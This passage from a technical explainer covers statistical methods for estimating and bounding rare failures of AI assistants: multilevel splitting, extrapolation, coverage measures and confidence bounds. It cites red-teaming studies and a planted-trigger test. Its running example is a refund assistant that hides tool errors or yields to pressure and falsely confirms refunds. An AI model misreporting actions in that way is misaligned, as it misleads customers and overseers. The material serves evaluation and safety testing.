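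Testers can also plant failures whose rate they know. In a copy of the shop's system, a colleague could make the assistant confirm a false refund whenever a customer mentions a certain product, without telling the people running the search. If 1 in 50,000 customers mention that product and the method works, the estimate should rise by about 2 in 100,000. This tests the search, the weights and the judge together, but only for the kinds of failure that people think to plant. A team that finds ten hidden trigger words could still miss mode B, which has no trigger word and typically takes six turns to develop.

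## Reaching rare failures in stages, and extrapolating to them

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that produces every important kind of failure. *Subset simulation*, also called *multilevel splitting*, works without one. Testers start with ordinary conversations, keep those that came closest to failure, and branch new conversations from them. They repeat this until failures are common.

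### A product of larger probabilities

Let $s(c)$ be a conversation's severity score and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m$ a series of thresholds, the last of which is failure itself. A conversation that reaches one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{m} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Four stages of 10% each give a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If all refund failures developed gradually, the stages might look like this:

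| Stage | What has happened | Share of previous stage | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer disputes a refusal | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | The assistant offers to make an exception | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | The assistant promises a refund | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | The assistant confirms a refund that doesn't exist | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

In practice, testers don't choose the thresholds in advance but take them from the scores:

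1. Draw 1,000 conversations from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores is the new threshold.
3. Cut a kept conversation at a random turn and let the simulated customer and the assistant continue from there. If the new version reaches the threshold, it replaces the old one. If not, the old version counts again. Nine such steps for each kept conversation bring the set back to 1,000.
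4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 conversations in the set are failures. The estimate is 0.1 for each threshold, multiplied by the share of failures in the last set.

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this takes $1{,}000 + 3 \times 900 = 3{,}700$ conversations. If the conversations in each set were independent, each of the four stages would add $0.9/100 = 0.009$ to the squared relative error. The total would be 0.036, which is a relative standard error of 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 conversations to reach the same error. A failure probability of 1 in a million takes two more stages, or 5,500 conversations in all, and the error would rise to 23%.

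### Why conversations suit branching

Testers can continue a conversation from any point, using the same user model and target model that produced the original ending. They therefore don't need importance weights or token probabilities, so both models can be closed.

Step 3 also keeps the conversations in the right proportions. Suppose every conversation has 8 turns. Let $h$ be the part before the cut, $e$ the old ending and $e'$ the new one. The probability of starting with the old version and moving to the new one is

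$$p(h)\,p(e \mid h) \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}\,p(e' \mid h).$$

Swapping $e$ and $e'$ gives the same value, so moves in the two directions balance. If conversations vary in length, testers have to accept a move from $T$ turns to $T'$ turns with probability $\min(1, T/T')$, because a longer conversation has more places to cut.

### A driver-assistance system on simulated highways

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used multilevel splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. OpenPilot had covered more than 10 million miles on public highways, but nobody had released rigorous statistics about its safety.

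The method needs only one number from each simulation, such as the shortest time to a collision. At each stage, it discards the safest simulations, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and makes random changes to the copies. Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot fails once per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. That rate applies to their simulated highway traffic, and it doesn't translate directly into crashes, because drivers who use OpenPilot are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

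They explain that, for a failure with probability $p$, the variance of the estimate divided by $p^2$ grows with $\log(1/p)$ under multilevel splitting and with $1/p$ under plain sampling. Unlike the cross-entropy method, splitting doesn't require a guess about the shape of the failure region. But they caution that the failure modes it finds depend on the number of samples and on how well the random changes explore the possibilities. This could explain why splitting gave low estimates in Arief and colleagues' experiment.

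### Turning random numbers into prompts

Eshra and colleagues call their staged method for language models RareTrap. A prompt has no natural small change, so they construct one. They draw a vector $z$ of 200 numbers from a normal distribution and convert it into 40 points, one for each position in the prompt:

$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z.$$

The points lie in the embedding space of a small *surrogate* model, which represents each token as a list of numbers. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, $Q$ is a random set of directions, and $R_\ell$ is a random rotation for position $\ell$. RareTrap puts the token nearest to each point into the prompt. To branch from a prompt, it changes the 200 numbers slightly and keeps the new version if the response is still severe enough.

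Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for two failures: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extremely repetitive responses. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for length. Each full stage has 1,000 prompts, and the worst 100 seed the next stage. The table shows some of the results for overlong responses, all with the same surrogate. The last column is the average number of failures plain sampling would find with the same number of prompts.

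| Target model | Estimated probability | Prompts used | Failures expected from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 | 1.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, RareTrap computes these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. So few are enough only when at least 10% of the prompts cause the failure, in which case RareTrap stops after plain sampling. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. Staging makes a large difference only for the rarest failures, which took 3,700 prompts.

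Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases. Each time, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling, and they limit their claims about accuracy to the range they checked. Individual estimates can still be well off. For the model Nemotron-Nano-9B, they estimated a probability of 0.93% for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and 1.5% for responses of at least 100,000. Unless the two runs used different random maps, at least one of these estimates is wrong by a sizeable margin, because every response of at least 100,000 tokens also has at least 20,000.

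The prompts are mostly meaningless strings of characters from different scripts. Using a different surrogate produced different strings and changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. The estimates therefore don't describe failure rates in deployment, as Eshra and colleagues warn.

### Rewriting the end of a story

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, branched from partly written text, which is closer to branching a conversation. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Every story began with the same words about a rhinoceros, and the model added 100 tokens. Among other things, they asked how often the story would be hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

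At each step, their program cut a story at some token and had the model write a new ending. Instead of a series of thresholds, they used a *tilted* distribution that favours extreme scores:

$$p_\lambda(c) \propto e^{-\lambda\,\phi(c)}\,p(c),$$

where $\phi$ is the readability score and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. They increased the tilt gradually, then combined the samples and reweighted them to recover the original distribution. With about 400 million tokens for each method, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could.

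They also checked the estimates by running several independent chains of edits, discarding samples where the chains disagreed, and comparing the results with those from half as many steps. Some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

Many of the extreme stories were hard to read because they were nonsense. In one, the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times, which the formula counts as a very long word. Testers would have to decide whether such text is the failure they care about or an error by the judge.

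### When the stages don't lead to failure

Staging works only if the severity score rises before the failure happens. If a judge gives every conversation 0 until the assistant confirms a false refund, nearly all of the first 1,000 conversations tie at 0, and there is no meaningful top 10% to keep. Ties can also bias the estimate in less extreme cases, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that RareTrap does not correct for this. Dorman and colleagues recommend finding a smoother measure that correlates with the failure, which requires knowing how the failure develops.

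Some failures are sudden even when the score has many possible values. In one of the RareTrap tests, the thresholds for response length went from 479 tokens to 992 and then to 20,000, because a response that fails to stop normally tends to continue until it reaches the limit. The method still worked because more than a third of the prompts in the last set produced responses that long. If only one in 10,000 had done so, the last stage would have been as difficult as plain sampling for a failure that rare.

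A score can work for one failure mode and miss another. Suppose the score rises when the refund assistant makes concessions. That helps the search find mode B, where the assistant gives in to pressure, but not mode A, where it hides a tool error, because mode A happens in calm conversations and without warning. Only about 2% of runs have a mode A failure in their first 1,000 conversations. In most other runs, the search branches from tense conversations and never finds mode A, so the estimate is around 8 in 100,000 instead of 10.

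If a mode A failure does appear in the first set, it passes every threshold. The second set will contain about ten copies of it, and the third about 100. A tenth of the third set then consists of failures, so the procedure stops with an estimate of $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate. All 100 failures come from one original conversation, but a formula that treats them as independent gives a relative standard error of only 16%.

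Milder versions of this problem affect every staged estimate, because branches share their opening turns. Regenerating a conversation from a late turn changes little, while regenerating it from an earlier turn often loses the progress towards failure, and the old version is then counted again. Testers should therefore record how many of the original conversations the final failures descend from. They should also repeat the whole procedure several times with new conversations and estimate the error from how much the runs differ. But even with 20 runs, there would be only a one-in-three chance that any run's first set included a mode A failure.

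### Which estimator is best depends on the cost of errors

For very small models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* computes a smoother severity score from the model's internal activations. The rare event is the model picking a certain token next, and the score is how far that token leads or trails its strongest competitor. A multilevel splitting method then searches the activations instead of the text. Its estimates were zero less often than those from importance sampling over text, but some of the activations it explores may not correspond to any text. The paper describes the estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

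The paper's more general contribution is a way to compare estimators. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it defines the loss

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how much worse underestimating is than overestimating. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, a case some earlier measures could not be used for. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha$ is 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low has the same loss as one that is ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$, the low estimate's loss is 4.8 times the high estimate's.

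The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method performed best. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third with an older method that recombines parts of the activations. With $\alpha = 2$, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who mainly wants to avoid releasing an unsafe model might prefer the older method, but even if it overestimates in one set of tests, it may not give an upper bound in another.

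The reference probabilities for the rarest events were uncertain too. At 1 in a billion, the reference value came from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Part of an estimator's apparent error at that level may therefore come from error in the reference value.

### Forecasting the worst query

Staged methods still have to produce the failure. Extrapolation predicts how common failures are beyond the range tested, which requires assuming how the pattern in the test results continues.

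Some queries are much more likely than others to get a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) build on this fact using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes as the number of values grows. Researchers can fit such a shape to the riskiest queries in a test and predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models by extrapolating from a small set of test prompts to a much larger one.

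For example, suppose one in 1,000 queries has a risk above 1 in a million, and a risk ten times higher is always ten times rarer. Among a million queries, the worst should then have a risk of around 1 in 1,000. But suppose one query in 100,000 is of a different kind, and half the replies to such queries are harmful. A million queries would include about ten of them, but a test with 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none, so the fitted shape would probably not reflect them. The forecast would also fail if people asked different questions after release than in the test.

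Estimating each query's risk by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of a specific handwritten harmful reply. Angell and colleagues point out that this probability can be tiny for a query that often gets other harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues use their importance-sampling estimates of each query's risk and don't fit a tail shape at all. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, they forecast that among $n$ new queries,

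$$P(\text{worst risk} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 0.1% of test queries have a risk above $\tau$, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does. The formula assumes the new queries are independent and come from the same distribution as the test queries. Above the highest risk in the test set, $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the forecast is zero for any number of new queries.

The test of the forecast pooled the 25 rewordings of each harmful query and used a random 30% to predict the risks of the other 70%. The predictions were close. But because the split was random, almost every query had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, not whether it would work for new kinds of request.

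### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Testers can also extrapolate from a version of the model that fails more often, such as a copy modified to stop refusing requests. Both versions give a score, called a *logit*, to every possible next token. Testers can blend them:

$$\text{logits}_\alpha = \alpha \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{modified}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original model's share of the blend. Testers measure the failure rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model.

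In a May 2026 test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling. The test used harmful requests that had received no harmful answer in 100 tries, and the task was to distinguish those that would get at least one in 100,000 tries from those that would get none. The 30-fold saving doesn't apply to measuring the probability of a harmful answer, because an estimate can be good enough to rank requests in this way and still be far from the true probability.

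Small errors in the measured failure rates grow when testers extend the line. Suppose they measure a failure rate of 30% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and find one failure in 100 responses at $\alpha = 0.6$. A line through these two points predicts a rate of about 1 in 9,300 for the original model. With two failures instead of one, it predicts about 1 in 1,850. Fitting the line to more points reduces this error, but not the risk that the true rates depart from the line beyond the measured range.

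The line will bend if several failure modes decline at different speeds. Even if each mode follows its own straight line, the logarithm of their combined rate will curve upwards, so the extrapolated rate is too low. Suppose the modified refund assistant hides tool errors (mode A) much more often than the original but gives in to pressure (mode B) no more often. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, mode A declines to 2 in 100,000, while mode B stays at 8 in 100,000. Where failures are common enough to measure, almost all of them are mode A. The testers would therefore predict a total of about 2 in 100,000, when the true rate is 10 in 100,000.

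## What a claim of coverage means

Testers often support a safety claim by reporting that their tests have high *coverage*. The word can refer to at least four quantities, and the same tests can score 100% on one and almost zero on another.

| What the tests cover | How testers compute it | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Listed attributes | The share of listed values, or combinations of values, that appear in at least one test | The testers tried what was on their list |
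| The space of conversations | The share of possible conversations, or of regions on some map of them, that contain a test | The tests are spread out, by the chosen measure |
| Probability mass | The total probability, under the reference distribution, of the kinds of conversation seen so far | The next conversation will probably be of a familiar kind |
| Failure modes | The share of all failure modes that the tests have revealed | Few kinds of failure are still unknown |

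Any set of tests covers practically none of the possible conversations, so the share covered is not a useful measure. Testers instead measure how different their tests are from one another. They also can't be sure what share of failure modes their tests cover, because nobody knows how many exist.

### Every pair of values in about 50 tests

Suppose the refund testers describe each conversation by ten attributes with five values each. The attributes might include the customer's tone, the reason for the refund, the number of demands and the refund tool's response. There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which is far too many to test. The number of value pairs is much smaller:

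$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125.$$

Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so the testers need at least 25 tests, and around 50 well-chosen ones can cover every pair. Engineers call such a set a *covering array*. It is useful because components that work correctly alone may cause a fault together (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016, *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*). The US standards agency NIST notes that the smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown.

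The 50 tests cover 100% of the value pairs but only about 0.0005% of the full combinations. They cover at most 40% of the 15,000 combinations of three values. If a failure requires an angry customer, a damaged item and a tool error, the tests may well miss it.

Covering arrays work best for software that fails every time it encounters a faulty combination. The refund assistant gives in to only 0.8% of customers who demand a refund at least three times, and it hides only 0.2% of tool errors. If each of these two conditions appears in ten of the 50 tests, the testers have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, even though the tests cover every pair.

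### Why conversations have no agreed catalogue

Any claim about listed attributes also depends on which attributes are listed. Vehicle testers start from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as motorways in dry weather. For that domain they compile a *scenario catalogue*, a list of traffic situations drawn from crash reports, recorded traffic and expert knowledge. One entry might be a car cutting in from the next lane, with a range of speeds and distances. A catalogue can omit something important, but physics, road layouts and traffic rules limit what it has to include. Different companies can also use the same catalogue.

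A shop can decide that its assistant handles only refunds, but customers can still write about anything, and the assistant has to respond. The effect of a message also depends on the earlier turns, so a list of possible messages would not cover the possible conversations. Researchers therefore choose their own attributes. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests by 12 kinds of risk and 9 capabilities, while *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses features such as politeness, slang and missing words.

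The closest thing to a catalogue may be the assistant's own policy. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service assistants with requests on either side of a policy condition, such as a rule that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. The paper assumes that the tester can't read the policy, so a language model infers the conditions from the assistant's replies. In one experiment, the model produced 126 statements about the policy. Combining these with 91 ways to vary a test gave 11,466 pairs, and one run could try only 400 of them.

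To check the method, Lin and colleagues planted eight policy faults in each of two assistants, one for an airline and one for a retailer. Their tests detected all the airline faults but only four of the retail ones. A policy also lists what the assistant should do, but not the ways customers might get it to do something else. If the shop forbade false refund confirmations in one sentence, a single test of that rule would almost certainly miss mode B, in which the assistant gives in to pressure.

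### Estimating the probability of something new

Testers can estimate how much probability mass they have covered without listing everything that could happen. They draw $n$ conversations from the reference distribution, sort them into behaviour classes, and count the classes that appear exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next conversation belongs to an unseen class is

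$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 30 classes appear exactly once in 10,000 conversations, the estimate is 0.3%. To see why, imagine removing one conversation and checking whether its class appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 30 of the 10,000 conversations, it doesn't. If the testers had drawn the conversations in a random order, there would have been a 0.3% chance that the last one showed them something new. In general, if class $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected unseen probability after $n-1$ draws is

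$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}.$$

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't recorded. He distinguishes the share of animals that belong to recorded species from the share of species that have been recorded.

The difference can be large. In the example, the classes seen so far account for about 99.7% of conversations, and unseen classes account for the other 0.3%. With 30 classes that appear once, that same 0.3% corresponds to about 30 unseen classes if every rare class has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but nearly 3,000 if every rare class has a probability of 1 in a million.

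The number of classes that appear exactly twice, $f_2$, helps distinguish these cases. A standard ecological estimate of the number of unseen classes is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. With $f_2 = 15$, this gives $900/30 = 30$. If the rare classes had a probability of 1 in a million, usually none would appear twice, which would suggest a very large number of unseen classes.

### When this limits unseen failures

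According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no test has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next test will expose one, because an error would be a new class and new classes also include harmless behaviour.

For conversations, this works only if failures never share a class with harmless conversations. Suppose the refund testers define classes by what the assistant writes. A false confirmation then belongs to the same class as a genuine one, because the wording is the same. That class may already have appeared hundreds of times, so the estimate doesn't cover false confirmations. If the testers also classify by whether the shop's database shows a refund, false confirmations get their own class and the estimate covers them.

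The testers can get almost any estimate by changing how they define the classes. If every exact wording is its own class, nearly all 10,000 conversations are unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If all conversations belong to one class, the estimate is zero. The testers therefore need to fix the classes before they see the results.

The estimate also has sampling error. A count of 30 could easily have been 20 or 40, so 0.3% is not a 95% upper bound. If no class appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is no more believable than an estimated failure rate of zero after a test without failures.

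For a failure that a judge can recognise, the rule of three is more useful. After 10,000 conversations without the failure, its bound is a tenth of the Good–Turing estimate in the example. Good–Turing is more useful for failures that nobody has thought of, which OpenAI's audit for new behaviours also looked for. But its estimate includes such a failure only if the testers would put it in a different class from everything seen so far.

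### What software testing shows about the estimate

Most of the evidence on this method comes from *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make other software crash. The classes are usually pieces of code that an input runs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines the *residual risk* as the probability that the next input triggers a bug not yet found. This risk is at most the probability that the input reaches new code, which is at most the expected number of new pieces of code it reaches.

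Good–Turing estimates the expected number of new discoveries in the next input, which can be far above the probability of making at least one. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The count of pieces reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 inputs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece, of which there are three, so the estimate is 3%. Conversation testers who label every turn need the same correction, because one conversation may contain several new behaviours.

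Across eight programs, the correction cut the median error to about a fifth. The estimate was still a loose upper limit on the risk from bugs, since most new code is harmless. On four programs with bugs, it was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual probability of triggering a bug.

These estimates assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but many fuzzers are adaptive. They save inputs that reach new code and generate variations of them, which makes further discoveries more likely. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error *adaptive bias* and finds that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk that remains after adaptive fuzzing. When the estimate reaches an acceptable level, an engineer may need to run the test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls to that level.

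The corrections for this bias are still inaccurate. In Lee and Böhme's tests with adaptive fuzzing, one existing estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program. Another, and their improved version of it, were typically 30 to 70 times too high. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach become reliable when the number of classes seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

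A search through conversations is likely to cause similar errors. If it finds a new failure and tries 50 variations, that class of failure no longer appears exactly once. The estimate goes down, although the testers have learned nothing about the classes the search hasn't found. Even a perfect estimate would describe what the search is likely to find next rather than what customers will encounter.

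### More failures or more kinds of failure

STELLAR is a search method for testing language-model applications. It chooses a combination of features, such as a topic, a tone and a type of spelling error, and has a language model write a matching prompt. A judge scores the application's reply. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines and alters the features of the prompts that got the worst replies. Sorokin and colleagues found that STELLAR exposed, on average, 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with.

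The search concentrates on whatever has already produced failures, so it finds many similar ones. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STELLAR-D, which also rewards prompts that differ from earlier failures and replaces some unsuccessful prompts with random new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like the earlier failures.

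To measure variety, they pooled the failures from every method and converted each prompt and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They grouped the embeddings into clusters, took an equal number of failures from each method, and calculated the share of clusters that each method's failures reached. The table gives averages over the models tested in two of the five applications. The combinatorial method aims to cover combinations of four features.

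| Method | Safety questions: failures found | Safety questions: clusters reached | Car control: failures found | Car control: clusters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% | 90 | 47% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% | 50 | 50% |
| Combinatorial | 83 | 61% | 57 | 28% |
| Random | 77 | 65% | 25 | 54% |

STELLAR-DS found over 40% fewer failures than STELLAR but reached slightly more clusters. Random testing found the fewest failures and the greatest variety. In the other three applications, STELLAR-DS reached at least as many clusters as random testing.

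On car control, the combinatorial method found more than twice as many failures as random testing but, surprisingly, reached only about half as many clusters. It may not have finished its list of combinations in the two hours allowed, but working through combinations doesn't guarantee varied failures.

This comparison uses equal numbers of failures, so it measures variety per failure. STELLAR's full set of failures is larger and might reach more clusters than the table shows. But in the original STELLAR study, random testing reached 92% of the clusters for the model Mistral 7B, while STELLAR reached 82% despite finding more failures.

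The percentages also leave out failures that no method found. On a BMW navigation assistant running GPT-5, STELLAR-DS reached 100% of the clusters, which means only that it found every cluster the other methods found. Each test was a single prompt, so a failure like mode B, which typically takes six turns, could not have appeared in any cluster. Sorokin and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

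### The share of tests is not the share of risk

An adaptive search also decides how many tests each risk gets, and it is easy to mistake that number for how common the risk is. CART first tries to cover every risk category. After that, it usually picks a category $r$ by drawing a plausible failure rate for each one,

$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1),$$

where $n_r$ is the number of tests so far and $f_r$ the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. Categories that have produced many failures, or that have had few tests, therefore get more attention.

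When Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents with this method, malicious tool registration accounted for the largest share of the tests and the most failures. They describe the results as a map of priorities and caution that the share of tests does not estimate how common a risk is in real use. The failure rate doesn't estimate that either, because it ranged from 8% to 77% for the same target model, Kimi K2.6, depending on which models wrote the tests and judged the replies.

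CART's 12 risks and 9 capabilities form a grid of 108 cells, which helps testers notice what they haven't tried. But a cell counts as covered after a single test. If the target model fails 5% of the time in that cell, one test has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

### What text embeddings can support

Testers who need to sort thousands of conversations often have no practical alternative to embeddings. Embeddings measure how similar texts are, so they are best suited to showing that tests are spread out. But similar texts can lead to very different behaviour. Sorokin and colleagues discard a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to another exceeds 0.8. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had a large effect, so some of the discarded prompts might have failed far more often than the ones that were kept.

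Embeddings are less useful for checking listed attributes. Two messages may have distant embeddings because they concern different products, even though both customers are equally angry. Testers can instead set the attributes when they generate each message, then have people check that the text matches.

For a Good–Turing estimate, embeddings can supply the behaviour classes, but the testers need a rule for deciding when a conversation belongs to a new class. A clustering program that always assigns a conversation to the nearest existing cluster will never find a new class. Other programs leave unusual items unassigned. Sorokin and colleagues tried one of these, DBSCAN, and it treated a large share of their data as noise. Suppose a program leaves 500 of 10,000 conversations unassigned. Treating each as its own class adds five percentage points to the estimated unseen probability, while treating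 them all as one class adds nothing.

Failure modes are the hardest to identify from embeddings, because failures in the same mode share a cause, and texts can be similar for other reasons. Before clustering the potential failures of BMW's car-control prototype, Sorokin and colleagues had a language model summarise each one, including what had changed in the car. An expert from BMW then reviewed 20 tests per cluster, and they merged related clusters into six types of failure.

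Two of their examples contain the same reply, in which the assistant confirms that it has closed the windows and switched off the headlights. In one case, it had done so without being asked. In the other, the driver had complained about the open windows and bright headlights, but the headlights hadn't changed. The second case is a false confirmation, much like the refund failure, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the reply alone.

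Testers can check whether a cluster is a single failure mode by correcting the suspected cause and rerunning each of the cluster's conversations several times, because the replies are random. If half of the conversations still fail as often as before, the cluster contains at least one other failure mode.

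## From failures found to risk bounded

Testers can make five kinds of claim about a failure. In order of strength, they are:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Methods that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure exists | One confirmed example | Any search, including adaptive stress testing and tree search |
| Its probability is at least $x$ | Confirmed failures, and a way to work out how likely they are under the reference distribution | Plain sampling, importance sampling, adding up the probabilities of known failures |
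| Its probability is about $x$ | The same, plus good grounds for believing that no common failure mode is missing | Plain sampling with enough failures; importance sampling or staged sampling, checked against an independent proposal |
| Its probability is at most $x$ under the reference distribution | A limit on everything the tests didn't show | Plain sampling with few or no failures; exhaustive calculation for very short replies |
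| Its probability is at most $x$ for any user | A limit that holds for every possible series of messages | Formal proof, so far only for small edits to fixed messages |

If importance sampling misses a failure mode, its estimate of the failure rate will be too low. The result can still support a lower bound on that rate, but not an upper bound.

For a single prompt, testers can get a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply without sampling error. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the different harmful replies they find. The total leaves out the replies they haven't found, so it can't exceed the true probability. They find these replies by steering the model towards harmful text, but calculate the probabilities using the unmodified model, so poor steering loosens the bound without making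 it invalid. The method suits short replies, because any one long conversation is too improbable to add much to the total.

### When a hard search finds nothing

Finding no failures in a hard search guarantees a weaker bound on risk than finding none in ordinary conversations.

Suppose a share $s$ of the search's $n$ conversations comes from the reference distribution, and the rest are targeted at likely failures. Let $\theta$ be the failure probability and $g$ the failure rate among the targeted conversations. The chance of finding no failures is

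$$\bigl(1 - s\theta - (1-s)g\bigr)^n \le (1 - s\theta)^n.$$

The two sides are equal if $g$ is zero, which happens when the search looks in the wrong places. A clean result can't rule that out. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$\theta_U \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and 10,000 conversations, the bound is 3 in 1,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for plain sampling. As with the defensive mixture, only the 1,000 ordinary conversations count towards the guarantee.

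The targeted conversations count for more if the testers can assume that they fail at least $k$ times as often as ordinary ones. The bound is then

$$\theta_U \approx \frac{3}{\bigl(s + (1-s)k\bigr)n}.$$

This equals the bound from plain sampling when $k$ is 1 and drops to about 3.3 in 100,000 when $k$ is 10.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes how testers might justify a $k$ of at least 1. They divide the possible inputs into types, keep the distribution within each type the same as in real use, and make only the more failure-prone types more common. The overall failure rate in the test is then at least as high as in real use. For the refund assistant, this could mean simulating more customers who repeatedly demand a refund, without changing how those customers write.

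The assumption fails if the testers are wrong about which types are failure-prone. For example, they might simulate mostly angry customers, even though the assistant is especially careful with them. Finding no failures doesn't show that the search was hard, so the evidence for $k$ has to come from elsewhere, such as failures in similar assistants.

### The final report on the refund assistant

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the testers' search turned up only mode A, in which the assistant hides a tool error. Their 10,000 targeted conversations gave an estimate of 2 in 100,000, with a 95% lower limit of 1.9 in 100,000. They then ran a separate plain sample of 10,000 conversations and found no failures. They could report:

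> In simulated conversations of up to 8 turns, version 4 of the assistant falsely confirms a refund in at least about 2 and at most 30 of every 100,000 conversations. Each limit has 95% confidence. The lower limit comes from 2,000 confirmed failures in 10,000 targeted conversations, all of them after an error in the refund tool. The upper limit comes from 10,000 ordinary conversations without a failure. Both limits depend on the simulated customer and the assumed rate of tool errors. They do not cover hostile users, later versions of the assistant, or differences between simulated and real customers.

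The upper limit is 15 times the lower one, and the true rate of 10 in 100,000 lies between them. In repeated tests, both limits would be correct at least 90% of the time. If the plain sample had contained one failure, the upper limit would have been 47 in 100,000.

These two samples take 20,000 conversations, not counting the search. If the testers have only 10,000 left after the search, they have to divide them:

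| Targeted conversations | Ordinary conversations | Lower limit per 100,000 | Upper limit per 100,000, if no failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 60 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 | 33 | 19 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 1.7 | 32 | 18 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1.4 | 30 | 22 |

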